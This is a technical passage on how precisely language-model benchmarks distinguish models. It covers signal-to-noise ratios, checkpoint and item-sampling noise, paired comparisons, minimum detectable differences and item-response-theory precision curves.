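If the mean score is the same in both formulas, it cancels, and the signal-to-noise ratio is the range of the models' scores divided by the checkpoint noise, σ. Its base-2 logarithm is therefore an effective resolution with that range as the full scale. Subtracting 1.79 from the effective resolution gives the bit rating. MMLU's ratio of 14 gives an effective resolution of 3.8 bits and a bit rating of 2.0.

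The results of Heineman and colleagues thus offer an indirect test of a rating in bits. One of their tables lists, for all 30 benchmarks, the signal-to-noise ratio for models of 1 billion parameters and the decision accuracy of models of 150 million. Decision accuracy correlates at 0.56 with the ratio and at 0.71 with its logarithm, so the rating in bits predicts it better. Each additional bit is associated with about seven more percentage points of decision accuracy. This evidence is weaker than 30 independent benchmarks would provide, because five of them are versions of the same test of arithmetic word problems.

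Theory predicts a steeper relationship. If two models' true scores differ by d and each observed score has noise σ, the observed difference has a standard deviation of √2 × σ. The better model then scores higher with probability Φ(d / (√2 × σ)), where Φ is the cumulative Gaussian distribution. Averaged over pairs of models spread evenly across the range, this probability is 87% at three bits and 93% at four.

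Many benchmarks fall well short of that. SQuAD, a reading test, has a ratio of 23.8, or 4.6 bits. If noise were the only problem, well over 90% of its decisions should be right, even allowing for noise in the large models' scores, but only 60% are. Some corpora must help small models on SQuAD more than they help large ones, and this difference repeats every time. It acts like distortion in a converter, which a measure of noise does not capture.

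### Three ways to raise the ratio

Heineman and colleagues also changed the benchmarks to test whether a higher ratio leads to better decisions. They ranked MMLU's 57 subjects by ratio and kept only the highest. Using the top 16 gave a higher ratio than using all 57, and decision accuracy rose by 2.6 points. On AutoBencher, a set of questions that a language model wrote from Wikipedia articles, keeping six topics raised decision accuracy by 5 points. In their online summary, they report that the MMLU subset also reduces scaling-law error by 32%.

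The selection and the test appear to use the same 25 corpora, which would inflate the result. Heineman and colleagues suggest that a low ratio may indicate faulty questions, because 10 of the 20 MMLU subjects with the most labeling errors are also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. This is weak evidence, since an overlap of seven would be expected by chance.

The second change was to average each model's score over its last five checkpoints. If the noise is independent across checkpoints, averaging reduces it by a factor of √5 and adds 1.2 bits. Decision accuracy rose from 68.9% to 71.3% when models were ranked by their average score on all 30 benchmarks. The effect on single benchmarks was small. Among the knowledge tests, it ranged from a loss of 0.9 points to a gain of 1.6 points. Scaling-law error fell on 20 of the 30 benchmarks. The modest gains make sense, because averaging checkpoints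 doesn't remove the noise from starting weights and data order.

The third change, which had by far the largest effect, was to measure how much probability a model assigns to the correct answer instead of counting correct answers. Heineman and colleagues took the negative logarithm of that probability and divided it by the answer's length in bytes to get a score called bits per byte, where lower is better. These bits measure how unexpected a text is to the model and are unrelated to a benchmark's bit rating. A small model that solves no mathematics problems has an accuracy of zero whatever its training data, but the probability it assigns to correct solutions still varies with the data.

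| Benchmark | Resolution with usual score | Resolution with bits per byte | Decision accuracy with usual score | Decision accuracy with bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.9 bits | 6.5 bits | 51% | 90% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 1.0 bits | 5.4 bits | 68% | 95% |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 0.3 bits | 2.8 bits | 46% | 77% |
| ARC Challenge | 2.7 bits | 5.5 bits | 83% | 95% |
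| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 3.6 bits | 3.9 bits | 74% | 95% |
| BoolQ | 0.6 bits | 6.0 bits | 48% | 62% |
| CommonsenseQA | 2.5 bits | 5.4 bits | 69% | 66% |

The resolutions in the table are the logarithms of the ratios that Heineman and colleagues report. Decision accuracy rose on 90% of the 30 benchmarks, and scaling-law error fell on 73%. But the number of bits gained poorly predicts the size of the improvement. HellaSwag gained 0.3 bits and 21 points of decision accuracy, while CommonsenseQA gained 2.9 bits and lost 3 points. Across all 30 benchmarks scored in bits per byte, the correlation between resolution and decision accuracy is only 0.44.

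The gains in mathematics also need a qualification, because decision accuracy applies the same metric to small and large models. The 90% on Minerva MATH therefore means that small models predicted which large models would assign more probability to correct solutions, which is easier than predicting which would solve more problems. Magnusson and colleagues tested the harder prediction by scoring small models on a similar measure of probability and large models on accuracy. On two programming benchmarks, small models predicted which large model would be more accurate for about 80% of pairs. On two mathematics benchmarks, they stayed near chance and passed 80% only when the large models were also scored by probability.

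### Two extreme models set the range

As with a bit rating, adding one unusually bad model can raise the signal. The signal also grows with the number of models, even if the benchmark stays the same. Eight draws from a Gaussian distribution span 2.8 standard deviations on average and twenty-five span 3.9, a difference of half a bit.

This problem hardly matters for the 25 corpora. Heineman and colleagues tried about twenty other measures of spread, and the standard deviation of the models' scores divided by their mean did almost as well as the range (R² of 0.566 against 0.569). The problem is more serious for their results on larger models, where the signal comes from as few as eight models from different developers.

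Twenty-five equally good models would have a ratio of about 3.9, or two bits, because noise widens the observed range. Fourteen of the 30 benchmarks have ratios below this when scored in the usual way. Their decision accuracy averages 55%, barely better than guessing, compared with 73% for the other sixteen. A ratio as low as GSM8K's 1.2 would almost never occur if checkpoint noise were the true random error of the final scores. One possible reason for such low ratios is that the formulas divide signal and noise by different means, which may not cancel when scores are close to zero.

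The estimate of noise has its own error. Heineman and colleagues drew random subsets from 30 checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model. With five checkpoints, the estimated noise was within 20% of the value from all 30 less than half the time on most benchmarks. With twenty, it was within 20% at least 95% of the time on most of them. An error of 20% changes the resolution by about 0.3 bits. On MMLU, subsets of five or ten never came within 20%, and the results suggest that one checkpoint scored far from the other 29. MMLU's signal-to-noise ratio at this size is 3.4, compared with 14.5 for the next smaller model and 7.5 for the next larger. That one checkpoint may have lowered MMLU's resolution by one bit or more.

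### Small models and a fixed set of questions

All the evidence on decisions comes from models far from the frontier. They have at most 1 billion parameters, and none were trained to follow instructions or to reason at length. In *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025), smaller models trained on the same data have much noisier scores, which sometimes point in the wrong direction.

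Heineman and colleagues calculated the ratio for models of up to 32 billion parameters, but did not test it against decisions for those models. The ratio changes greatly with model size. Between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, the effective resolution of SocialIQA, a test of social common sense, falls from 3.1 bits to 1.0, while MBPP's rises from −0.2 to 1.8 as models become able to write working programs. A benchmark's effective resolution therefore applies to only one size of model. Outsiders also cannot calculate the ratio for most frontier models, because companies rarely publish checkpoints.

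Developers who do have checkpoints already use the ratio. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open language models, measured noise on the last 50 checkpoints of a 13-billion-parameter model and signal on ten outside models trained with similar computing power. The developers then replaced samples of 1,000 questions with full benchmarks where they could. They dropped BoolQ, on which models kept switching between mostly yes and mostly no answers. They also removed CruxEval, a test of predicting a program's output, from the suite's average because it added too much noise.

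Checkpoint noise doesn't include the error from the choice of questions, since every checkpoint answers the same ones. This omission matters more for smaller benchmarks. AutoBencher has 33,000 questions, so the standard error from their choice is below 0.3 points, while its checkpoint noise at 13 billion parameters is about 0.7 points. OpenBookQA, another set of science questions, has only 500. Its checkpoint noise is about 1.3 points, but the choice of questions adds a standard error of 2.1 points. Including both sources of error would lower OpenBookQA's resolution by nearly a bit, or by less for models that answer the same questions, because they share part of the error from that choice.

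Decision accuracy is an imperfect measure because it counts every pair of corpora equally, whereas a developer picks one corpus and cares how much worse it is than the best. Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, calculates the worst-case loss for a given decision accuracy. Moving the worst of the 25 corpora to first place reverses only 24 of the 300 pairs. Decision accuracy would still be 92%, higher than any of the small model sizes achieved, but the developer would lose 7.6 points of average accuracy. In the actual data, the corpus that the small models ranked first was within one point of the best for 4 of the 13 sizes.

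### Measures of spread with little or no noise

Other researchers rate benchmarks mainly by how far apart they spread models. Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark²*, define a discriminability score:

discriminability = (standard deviation of scores / mean score) × √(share of model pairs more than 2 points apart).

The only allowance for error is the 2-point threshold, which is the same for every benchmark. Among eleven models, AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, scores 0.74, while MATH-500, which has 500 mathematics problems, scores 0.16. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, so one lucky answer can push a pair of models over the threshold. The models' scores range from 0 to 53% on AIME and from 49% to 87% on MATH-500. At the middle of these ranges, the standard error from the choice of problems is about 8 points on AIME and 2 on MATH-500. The effective resolution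 is then 2.7 bits for AIME and 4.2 for MATH-500, so MATH-500 now ranks higher.

Dividing by the mean also makes the first factor depend on whether results are reported as accuracy or error rates. If models average 80% accuracy with a standard deviation of 10 points, the factor is 0.125. If the same results are reported as error rates, the mean is 20% and the factor is 0.5. In a signal-to-noise ratio, the mean cancels as long as signal and noise are divided by the same mean.

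Qian and colleagues found that choosing questions only to spread models apart made the rankings less consistent than choosing questions at random. When they kept the 35% of questions that contributed most to discriminability, the discriminability score rose from 0.34 to 0.48. But when they repeatedly resampled the questions, the resulting model rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.50 with one another, compared with 0.59 for a random 35% of the questions. The correlation rose to 0.69 when they also removed questions that smaller models often answered correctly and larger models of the same family got wrong.

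*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) bases its discriminability index on the Gini mean difference, the average gap over all pairs of models. On one of the paper's proof-writing tasks, the average gap is 34 points among all 24 models tested and 2.4 points among the top five. The paper reports confidence intervals of one to two points either way for these five, but the index does not use them. Noise adds to the average gap, as it does to the range. Two equally good models, each with noise σ, differ by 1.13σ on average.

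*Cetvel* (2025), a benchmark suite for Turkish, comes closer to including an error estimate. It reports Gini coefficients with confidence intervals from resampling. The coefficient is half the average gap between two models' scores, divided by the mean score. It is 0.03 for XCOPA, a test of cause and effect, and 0.34 for a test of proverbs. The intervals show how precisely the data determine the spread between models, but they do not compare that spread with the noise in a single model's score.

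Heineman and colleagues also tried the Gini coefficient as their measure of signal and report an R² of 0.09 with decision accuracy. This test was probably unfair. By their formulas, the Gini coefficient is a constant multiple of another measure they tried, the average gap divided by the mean, which has an R² of 0.55. Multiplying by a constant cannot change R², so either one of the figures is wrong or the two calculations treated noise differently.

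## The case for judging each pair of models separately

Bit ratings and signal-to-noise ratios assign one number to a whole benchmark. A rival view is that a benchmark has no single resolution, because the noise in a score gap depends on which two models are compared. On this view, evaluators should report for each pair the difference in scores, its standard error, and the minimum detectable difference, which is the smallest true gap the comparison would reliably detect.

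In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Miller of Anthropic worked out the statistics of this approach for language models. Miller suggests a table with a row for each pair, giving the difference, its standard error, a 95% confidence interval and the correlation between the two models' item scores. Sida Wang of Meta made the fullest measurements, comparing more than 100,000 pairs of models for *Measuring all the noises of LLM evals*.

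### Prediction noise and data noise

Data noise comes from the choice of items, and prediction noise comes from the model, which picks its words partly at random and may solve an item on one run and fail it on the next. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026), one model's score rose from 249 to 252 on a second run of the same 294 items, a larger difference than the leader's one-item lead in the main ranking. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) describes two configurations of a coding agent that differed by 0.054 after one run each but by only 0.0035 after three, because one unusually low score had created the apparent lead.

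The two kinds of noise add up to a familiar total. Let u be a model's probability of solving a particular item, so that the average of u over all items is the accuracy p. A single answer to that item has variance u(1 − u), and the average of this over items is the prediction variance. The data variance is the variance of u from item to item. Then

prediction variance = mean of u(1 − u) = p − mean of u²

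data variance = mean of u² − p²

total variance = p − p² = p(1 − p).

The standard error √(p(1 − p)/n) therefore includes both data noise and prediction noise, but it doesn't show how much comes from each. All the noise is data noise if a model always repeats its answers, because u is then 0 or 1 on every item. If the model guesses at random among four options, all of it is prediction noise, since u is 0.25 on every item. In one of Miller's examples, u is spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the prediction variance is 1/6 and the data variance is 1/12.

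Repeated runs on the same items and scores from successive checkpoints reveal only prediction noise. Wang criticizes the confidence intervals for Terminal-Bench, a set of fewer than 100 command-line tasks, because they are based on repeated runs alone. If one model solves 50 of 100 true-or-false questions and another solves 52, the gap could easily be due to which questions were sampled, even if both models give the same answers on every run.

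Miller advises against lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, to suppress prediction noise. At a temperature of zero, a model always gives its likelier answer to a true-or-false question, so every u becomes 0 or 1. If u was spread evenly before, the data variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4 and the total stays the same. Wang found this pattern on CRUXEval, where most of the noise is data noise at a temperature of 0.2 and prediction noise at 0.8, with similar totals. Agents' scores vary between runs even at a temperature of zero. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks and found standard deviations above 1.5 points at that setting.

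### Subtracting item by item

When two models answer the same items, an evaluator can subtract their scores on each item and then average the differences. Let A and B be the two models' scores on a random item, and let a and b be their deviations from the models' average scores. The squared deviation of the difference is (a − b)² = a² + b² − 2ab. Averaging over items gives

Var[A − B] = Var[A] + Var[B] − 2Cov[A, B],

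and the standard error of the score gap is √(Var[A − B]/n). The covariance is positive when the models tend to succeed on the same items. If each model answers its own separate draw of items, the covariance is zero and the variances simply add.

In the table below, 1 means a correct answer and 0 a wrong one. Models B and C each score ten points lower than model A.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Mean | Variance |
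|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| A − B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.29 |
| A − C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.49 |

A and B have four correct answers in common out of ten items. Their covariance is 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.1, which lowers the variance of the difference from 0.49 to 0.29. C's successes are unrelated to A's, so their covariance is zero and pairing does not reduce the variance. With 1,000 items in the same proportions, the standard error of the gap would be 1.7 points between A and B and 2.2 points between A and C.

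Items that both models solve or both fail add nothing to the gap. The discordance rate d is the share of items that only one of the two models solves. The squared difference between the models' scores A and B is 1 on those items and 0 on all others, so Var[A − B] = d − gap². For closely matched models, gap² is tiny, and the standard error of the gap over n items is about √(d/n).

McNemar's test, the usual test for paired right-or-wrong results, uses only the items that one model passes and the other fails. On *Legal Research Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 passed 52 questions that GPT-5.5 failed, and GPT-5.5 passed 39 that Claude failed. The gap of 13 questions has a standard error of √(52 + 39), or 9.5, so it is 1.36 standard errors. Two equally good models would show a gap at least this large 17% of the time.

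For 40 comparisons among small open models, Kotawala calculated that an unpaired test needs a median of 2.15 times as many items as a paired one, so pairing is worth about half a bit. The ratio ranged from 1.33 to 5.39, depending on the pair of models and the benchmark.

The method requires results for every item, which many developers do not publish, and both models must be tested on exactly the same task. Jarmak discarded one planned pairing because one agent would have received a transformed copy of the code repository and the other the original, even though the task labels matched.

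### Averaging answers as well as pairing

Pairing can only cancel data noise. The two models' random choices are independent of each other, so their prediction variances add:

Var[A − B] = Var[u_A − u_B] + prediction variance of A + prediction variance of B.

Averaging several answers to each item reduces the last two terms but not the first. The two techniques therefore reduce different parts of the noise. Wang shows how they combine for models near 50% accuracy on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems.

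| Comparison on HumanEval | Standard error of the gap | Gap needed at the 5% level | Bits gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6 points | 11 points | 0 |
| Unpaired, answers averaged | 4 points | 8 points | 0.5 |
| Paired | 4 points | 8 points | 0.5 |
| Paired, answers averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points | 1.5–2.5 |

The bits in the last column are the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which the gap needed shrinks. Either technique alone gains half a bit, but together they gain much more than one bit.

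A model of item difficulty that Wang fitted to the data explains why. Good models solve some items nearly always and others almost never, and the U-shaped Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution describes the spread of u well. For this distribution, half of p(1 − p) is data variance and half is prediction variance. If two models also had the same u on every item, pairing would remove all the data variance, and averaging enough answers would remove all the prediction variance. Either one would halve the total variance, reducing 11 points to about 8, and using both would leave no noise. Real models differ somewhat in which items are hard for them, which accounts for the remaining 2 to 4 points.

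Across benchmarks, Wang found that the prediction noise in a paired comparison usually exceeds the data noise. On MATH-500, the standard error from data noise is typically less than half of that from prediction noise. The imbalance is greatest between closely related models. For two training runs that began from the same checkpoint and were tested on SWE-bench Verified, Wang found that the data noise in their difference was only about a sixth of the prediction noise. Averaging 36 predictions would reduce the prediction noise to a sixth of its original size as well. The two noises add in quadrature, so the total would be √2/6, or about 0.24, of the original standard error, a gain of about 2 bits. If all the noise had been prediction noise, the gain would have been 2.6 bits.

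Wang calculated the figure for 36 predictions but did not test it. A smaller experiment comparing two runs is consistent with it. An unpaired analysis showed no meaningful difference between the runs. With pairing, the gap was 1.7 standard errors, and averaging over five consecutive checkpoints increased it to 3.5. That is a gain of one bit, close to the 1.1 bits that Wang's calculation gives for five predictions.

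Averaging also changes what the comparison measures. If one model answers every question correctly 60% of the time and another 90% of the time, their average scores differ by 30 points. Yet a user who asks each question many times and takes the most common answer would get everything right with either model. With enough answers, even a one-point advantage becomes statistically significant, so someone still has to decide whether a difference that small matters.

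### The minimum detectable difference

A standard error describes a comparison that has already taken place. Before running one, an evaluator can ask how large a true gap would have to be for the test to find it. If the true gap were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the threshold for significance at the 5% level, noise would push the observed gap below it half the time. To succeed 80% of the time, the true gap must be 0.84 standard errors larger still, which makes 2.80 in all. With the standard error from above,

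minimum detectable difference = 2.80 × √(d/n).

For a stricter 1% level, 1.96 becomes 2.58 and the multiplier becomes 3.42. *PolyRoute* (Khan and K S, 2026) applies this version to its own benchmark, in which systems send each of 322 customer messages, written in twelve languages, to one of three departments. The paper's five fine-tuned multilingual systems score between 93.8% and 96.6%, so the largest gap is 2.8 points. On average, two of these systems disagree on 3.6% of the messages. The smallest gap the benchmark can reliably detect is therefore 3.42 × √(0.036/322), or 3.6 points, so it is too small to rank these systems reliably. It is still slightly too small at the 5% level, where the smallest detectable gap is 3.0 points. Detecting a gap of 2.8 points at the 1% level would take about 540 messages.

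The discordance rate is hard to reduce. Three copies of the best PolyRoute system that differ only in their training seed still disagree on 2.7% of messages. At that rate, the minimum detectable difference is 3.1 points.

When answers vary from run to run, the formula can include the number of answers per item. In an example with 198 items, Miller calculates that ten answers per item instead of one would lower the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. However, Miller mistakenly uses 1/9 for Var[u_A − u_B]. The example assumes scores with a variance of 1/12 and a correlation of 0.5, which give 1/12. With that value, the difference falls from 12.9 points to 6.8, a gain of 0.9 bits.

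Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, propose that evaluators commit to the minimum detectable difference before a test by writing down the number of items, an upper limit on the discordance rate and the two error rates. They study quantization, which compresses a model by storing its weights with fewer bits and may make it less accurate. With 500 items, the minimum detectable difference is 4.0 points if the discordance rate is 10% and 2.8 points if it is 5%. The largest change in their pilot study was 3.2 points, which would be detectable at the 5% rate but not at the 10% rate. They had not kept the results for individual items, so they could not tell which rate applied.

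Setting the target first matters because the observed gap is a poor guide to what a test could have found. Kotawala's resolution ratio uses the observed gap, measured in standard errors, then squared and divided by 2.80². On HellaSwag, two models differed by 0.46 points, which is just significant at the 5% level under one version of McNemar's test (p = 0.049). The ratio is about one half, so a test would need about twice as many items to detect a gap of this size reliably. Kotawala acknowledges that for a single pair the ratio contains no more information than the p-value.

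Benchmark designers can use the minimum detectable difference to decide how many questions to include, if the calculation matches how people will use the benchmark. Sourada, Vendrame and Hajič (2026), in *Music I Care About*, report that 300 questions about pieces of music can detect a 6-point gap and 1,500 can detect a 2-point gap. But their test compares models over ten random subsets of each size, so it uses ten times as many answers as a single benchmark of that size. If the variance of the difference is about p(1 − p), as it is for many benchmarks, one set of 300 questions would reliably detect only gaps of about 8 points or more.

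### Why one error bar per model can fail

Most leaderboards that show uncertainty give each model one error bar. Wang argues that no such set of bars can be right for every comparison. Suppose models B and B′ are nearly identical and A is very different from both. The score gap between B and B′ is then much less noisy than the gap between either of them and A.

With three models, a leaderboard could get around this by giving A a long error bar and the twins, B and B′, short ones. This no longer works once we add A′, a near-twin of A. Suppose the standard error of the difference is 0.5 points within each pair of twins and 3 points between the families. Comparing two models by their error bars means adding their variances, so the variances for A and A′ must add up to 0.25, and so must those for B and B′, which makes the total for all four 0.5. But the variances for A and B must add up to 9,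 and so must those for A′ and B′, which makes the total 18, so no set of four error bars can fit every pair.

Among neighboring models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, Kotawala found correlations between item scores ranging from 0.45 to 0.99. For two models with similar accuracy, the standard error of the gap between them is proportional to √(1 − correlation), so it is about seven times as large at 0.45 as at 0.99, a difference of 2.9 bits on the same questions. One pair differed by 6.6 points, mainly because of a few subjects. Confirming that gap would take 432 questions if they were independent, but Kotawala estimated 13,621 after correcting for similar results within each subject.

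Testing every pair raises the chance of a false alarm, because K models make K(K − 1)/2 pairs and each test can produce one. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models and found that testing all six pairs at the 5% level produced at least one false difference 19% of the time. The standard remedy is a stricter threshold for each test. In a real comparison of six small models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions, five of the fifteen pairs differed significantly before this correction and three after it. Pairing the models' answers by question reduced the standard error from about 1.6 points to 1.3, but five pairs differed significantly before correction with or without it.

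### A typical noise level for each benchmark

Wang's own measurements weaken the argument against a single number. On most benchmarks, the standard error of the gap between two models of similar accuracy is close to

SE(A − B) ≈ √(p(1 − p)/n),

where the models answer each item once. This is the same as the standard error of one model's score. Comparing two models doubles the variance, but pairing roughly halves it again, as the Beta distribution implies. Any pair on the benchmark then has about the same noise at a given accuracy, and a reader can estimate it from the number of items and the score alone.

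The rule works reasonably well for PolyRoute, which Wang did not study. The five systems average 95% accuracy, so the rule gives a minimum detectable difference of 4.2 points, compared with 3.6 from the measured discordance. On *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, the two approaches also give nearly the same result. Paired tests corrected for multiple comparisons separate 154 of the 378 pairs of models, and checking whether the models' individual intervals overlap separates 155.

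For a paired comparison, the bit rating formula can use SE(A − B)/√2 as σ, the noise in a single score. On the 500-item benchmark at 50% accuracy, this lowers σ from 2.24 points to 1.58 and raises the rating over a ten-point range from 0.4 bits to 0.9. The gap needed for significance at the 5% level falls from 6.2 points to 4.4.

Wang lists several exceptions to the rule. On multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, models that score near chance have paired noise closer to that of unrelated answers. Two entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard are also an exception, because one system was a filtered version of the other and did not generate new answers.

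Prediction noise is also part of the reason the rule holds. Even two copies of the same model disagree on many items if each answers once. Under the Beta distribution, this disagreement alone produces a variance of p(1 − p), and the correlation between the copies is only 0.5. A correlation of 0.99, like the highest one on MMLU-Pro, is possible only if prediction noise is almost absent, and then the noise in a gap depends on how similar the two models are. Averaging many answers to each item, as Miller and Wang recommend, has the same effect. On HumanEval, the paired standard error after averaging ranges from about 1 to 2 points, so a single rating for averaged scores could be off by up to one bit. A rating for one answer per item varies much less across pairs.

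## The case for a precision curve instead of one number

A benchmark can't tell two models apart if both fail every question, as weak models might on graduate physics, or if both get every question right, as strong models might on primary-school arithmetic. It is therefore precise over only part of the capability range, and a single rating averages that part with the rest. This is the argument for giving each benchmark a curve that shows its measurement error at each level of capability. Such curves come from educational testing, where they are a standard product of item response theory.

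### Ability, difficulty and information

Item response theory gives each test taker a latent ability, θ, which nobody observes directly but which a statistician can infer from right and wrong answers. In the two-parameter logistic model, each item has a difficulty, b, and a discrimination, a. The probability that a model of ability θ solves the item is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

An item's difficulty is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of solving it, and its discrimination is how sharply that chance rises around that point. With a discrimination of 1, a model solves the item 88% of the time if its ability is two units above the difficulty and 12% of the time if it is two units below. Statisticians estimate all the abilities, difficulties and discriminations together from a table of which models solved which items. Truong and Koyejo point out that when the test taker is an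 agent, the estimated ability partly reflects the software that runs the model.

To find out how precisely an item measures ability, one can convert the noise in its score into units of ability. The score is 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of √(P(1 − P)). Differentiating the formula for P gives the slope of the curve, aP(1 − P). Dividing the noise by the slope gives an error in ability of 1 / (a√(P(1 − P))), and one over its square is the item's Fisher information:

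item information = a²P(1 − P).

If the items are independent, their information adds up to a total I(θ), and the standard error of the estimated ability is about 1/√I(θ).

An item is most informative for a model whose ability equals its difficulty, where P is 0.5 and the information is a²/4. An item that the model solves 95% of the time provides 19% of that maximum, and one it solves 99% of the time provides only 4%. It therefore takes about 25 items at the 99% level to provide as much information about the model's ability as one item at its own level. The formula is symmetric, so items that a model solves 1% of the time are as uninformative as those it solves 99% of the time. Information is proportional to the square of discrimination, so an item with twice the discrimination provides four times the information at its peak.

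The standard error of accuracy can fall even as estimates of ability become less precise. For 500 equally difficult items with a discrimination of 1, it falls from 2.2 points at 50% accuracy to 1.0 at 95%, while the standard error of ability rises from 0.09 to 0.21. Scores vary less near the ceiling, but accuracy changes so little with ability there that a small error in the score corresponds to a large error in ability.

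### A benchmark as a sensor

Ihle and Bynke, in *A benchmark is a sensor*, an online forum post, apply the same reasoning to whole benchmarks. They need a capability scale that many benchmarks share, and use the Epoch Capabilities Index of the research group Epoch AI. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They fitted one S-shaped curve per benchmark to 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

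score = sigmoid( slope × (capability − difficulty) ), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

This is the two-parameter formula applied to the score on a whole benchmark. The difficulty is the capability at which a model scores 50%, and the slope is steep if the benchmark's tasks are similarly difficult. The unit of capability is arbitrary. Epoch AI scales the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

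A benchmark's score then works like the reading of a sensor. To find the error in capability, Ihle and Bynke divide the noise in the score by the steepness of the curve at that score:

capability error = σ / (slope × score × (1 − score)).

They take σ from the scatter of actual scores around the fitted curve. This scatter comes partly from which items happen to be in the benchmark, but also from models with unusual strengths. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than its general capability predicted.

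Ihle and Bynke use FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, as an example. A score of 50% corresponds to 161.6 ± 0.75 index points. A score of 95% would correspond to 176 ± 4 points. The error is 5.3 times as large at the higher score, so the same benchmark provides log2(4/0.75), or about 2.4, fewer bits there.

All of that loss comes from the curve flattening, because the calculation uses the same σ at every score. Ihle and Bynke warn that this assumption is poor near the ends of the curve, where scores scatter less. If the noise came only from sampling items, σ would shrink in proportion to √(P(1 − P)). The error at 95% would then be about 1.7 points, and the loss would halve to 1.2 bits. The true loss probably lies between the two estimates, depending on how much of the scatter comes from models' particular strengths.

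Epoch AI uses a cruder version of the same idea for its separate indexes in fields such as mathematics. It gives a model an index for a field only if the model scores between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in that field.

Another forum post, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, compares the index to IQ and argues that modelling assumptions determine the intervals on its scale. Wallmark, Josefsson and Wiberg (2024), in *Introducing Flexible Monotone Multiple Choice Item Response Theory Models and Bit Scales*, make a similar point about every latent scale. Stretching or compressing any part of the scale doesn't change how well the model fits the data, as long as the order of abilities stays the same and the curves change to match. An error of 4 points at the top of the index is therefore not strictly comparable with an error of 0.75 points in the middle.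 The number of standard errors between two given models is a safer measure, because stretching the scale changes the distance and the error together.

### Width against precision

Benchmark designers can shape the precision curve by choosing how difficult the items are, but they face a trade-off. The area under one item's information curve is

∫ a²P(1 − P) dθ = a ∫ dP = a,

whatever the item's difficulty. Making an item harder moves its information to higher abilities without adding any. The table compares two benchmarks of 500 items, all with a discrimination of 1. In one, every item has a difficulty of 0. In the other, the difficulties are spread evenly from −5 to 5.

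| Model's ability | Accuracy, equal difficulties | Standard error of ability, equal difficulties | Accuracy, spread difficulties | Standard error of ability, spread difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.09 | 50% | 0.14 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.14 | 70% | 0.15 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.34 | 87% | 0.17 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.90 | 97% | 0.27 |

Equal difficulties are better by 0.7 bits for a model in the middle, but spread difficulties are better by one bit at an ability of 4 and by 1.7 bits at 6.

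The better design depends on how much the models differ. *Point singularities and suprathreshold stochastic resonance in optimal coding* studies a similar problem, an array of detectors that each respond when a signal plus noise exceeds a threshold. When the noise is high, the array conveys the most information about the signal if all thresholds equal the signal's average value. As the noise falls, the best thresholds split into clusters. A benchmark item resembles such a detector, where the threshold is the item's difficulty and the noise is inversely proportional to its discrimination. A benchmark for models of similar ability should therefore concentrate its items at their level, while a benchmark for models of very different sizes should spread them out.

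### Gaps in difficulty

Even a benchmark with a wide range of difficulties can have few or no items at some difficulties within that range. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) placed the items of 25 benchmarks on a difficulty axis from 0 to 1, using a simpler statistical model in which all items have the same discrimination. For most benchmarks, they estimated the difficulties from the results of 12 AI models, with 1.7 to 397 billion parameters, that attempted each item up to 32 times.

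Their measure of coverage is the maximum gap, the longest stretch of the difficulty axis without an item. They prove that this gap limits what the benchmark can detect. Suppose training improves a model only on problems within one range of difficulty. If that range is wider than the maximum gap, enough repeated runs will reveal the improvement. Otherwise, the range may contain no items, in which case no number of runs will reveal it.

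Eight of the 25 benchmarks have a largest gap of at least 0.10. The largest gaps in the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME are 0.18 and 0.16, and the five largest gaps in each edition cover about half the axis. Much of this is because each edition has only 30 problems. If 30 difficulties were scattered at random, the largest gap would average about 0.13. Size doesn't explain HumanEval's largest gap of 0.165, because randomly scattering its 164 problems would leave a largest gap of about 0.03 on average.

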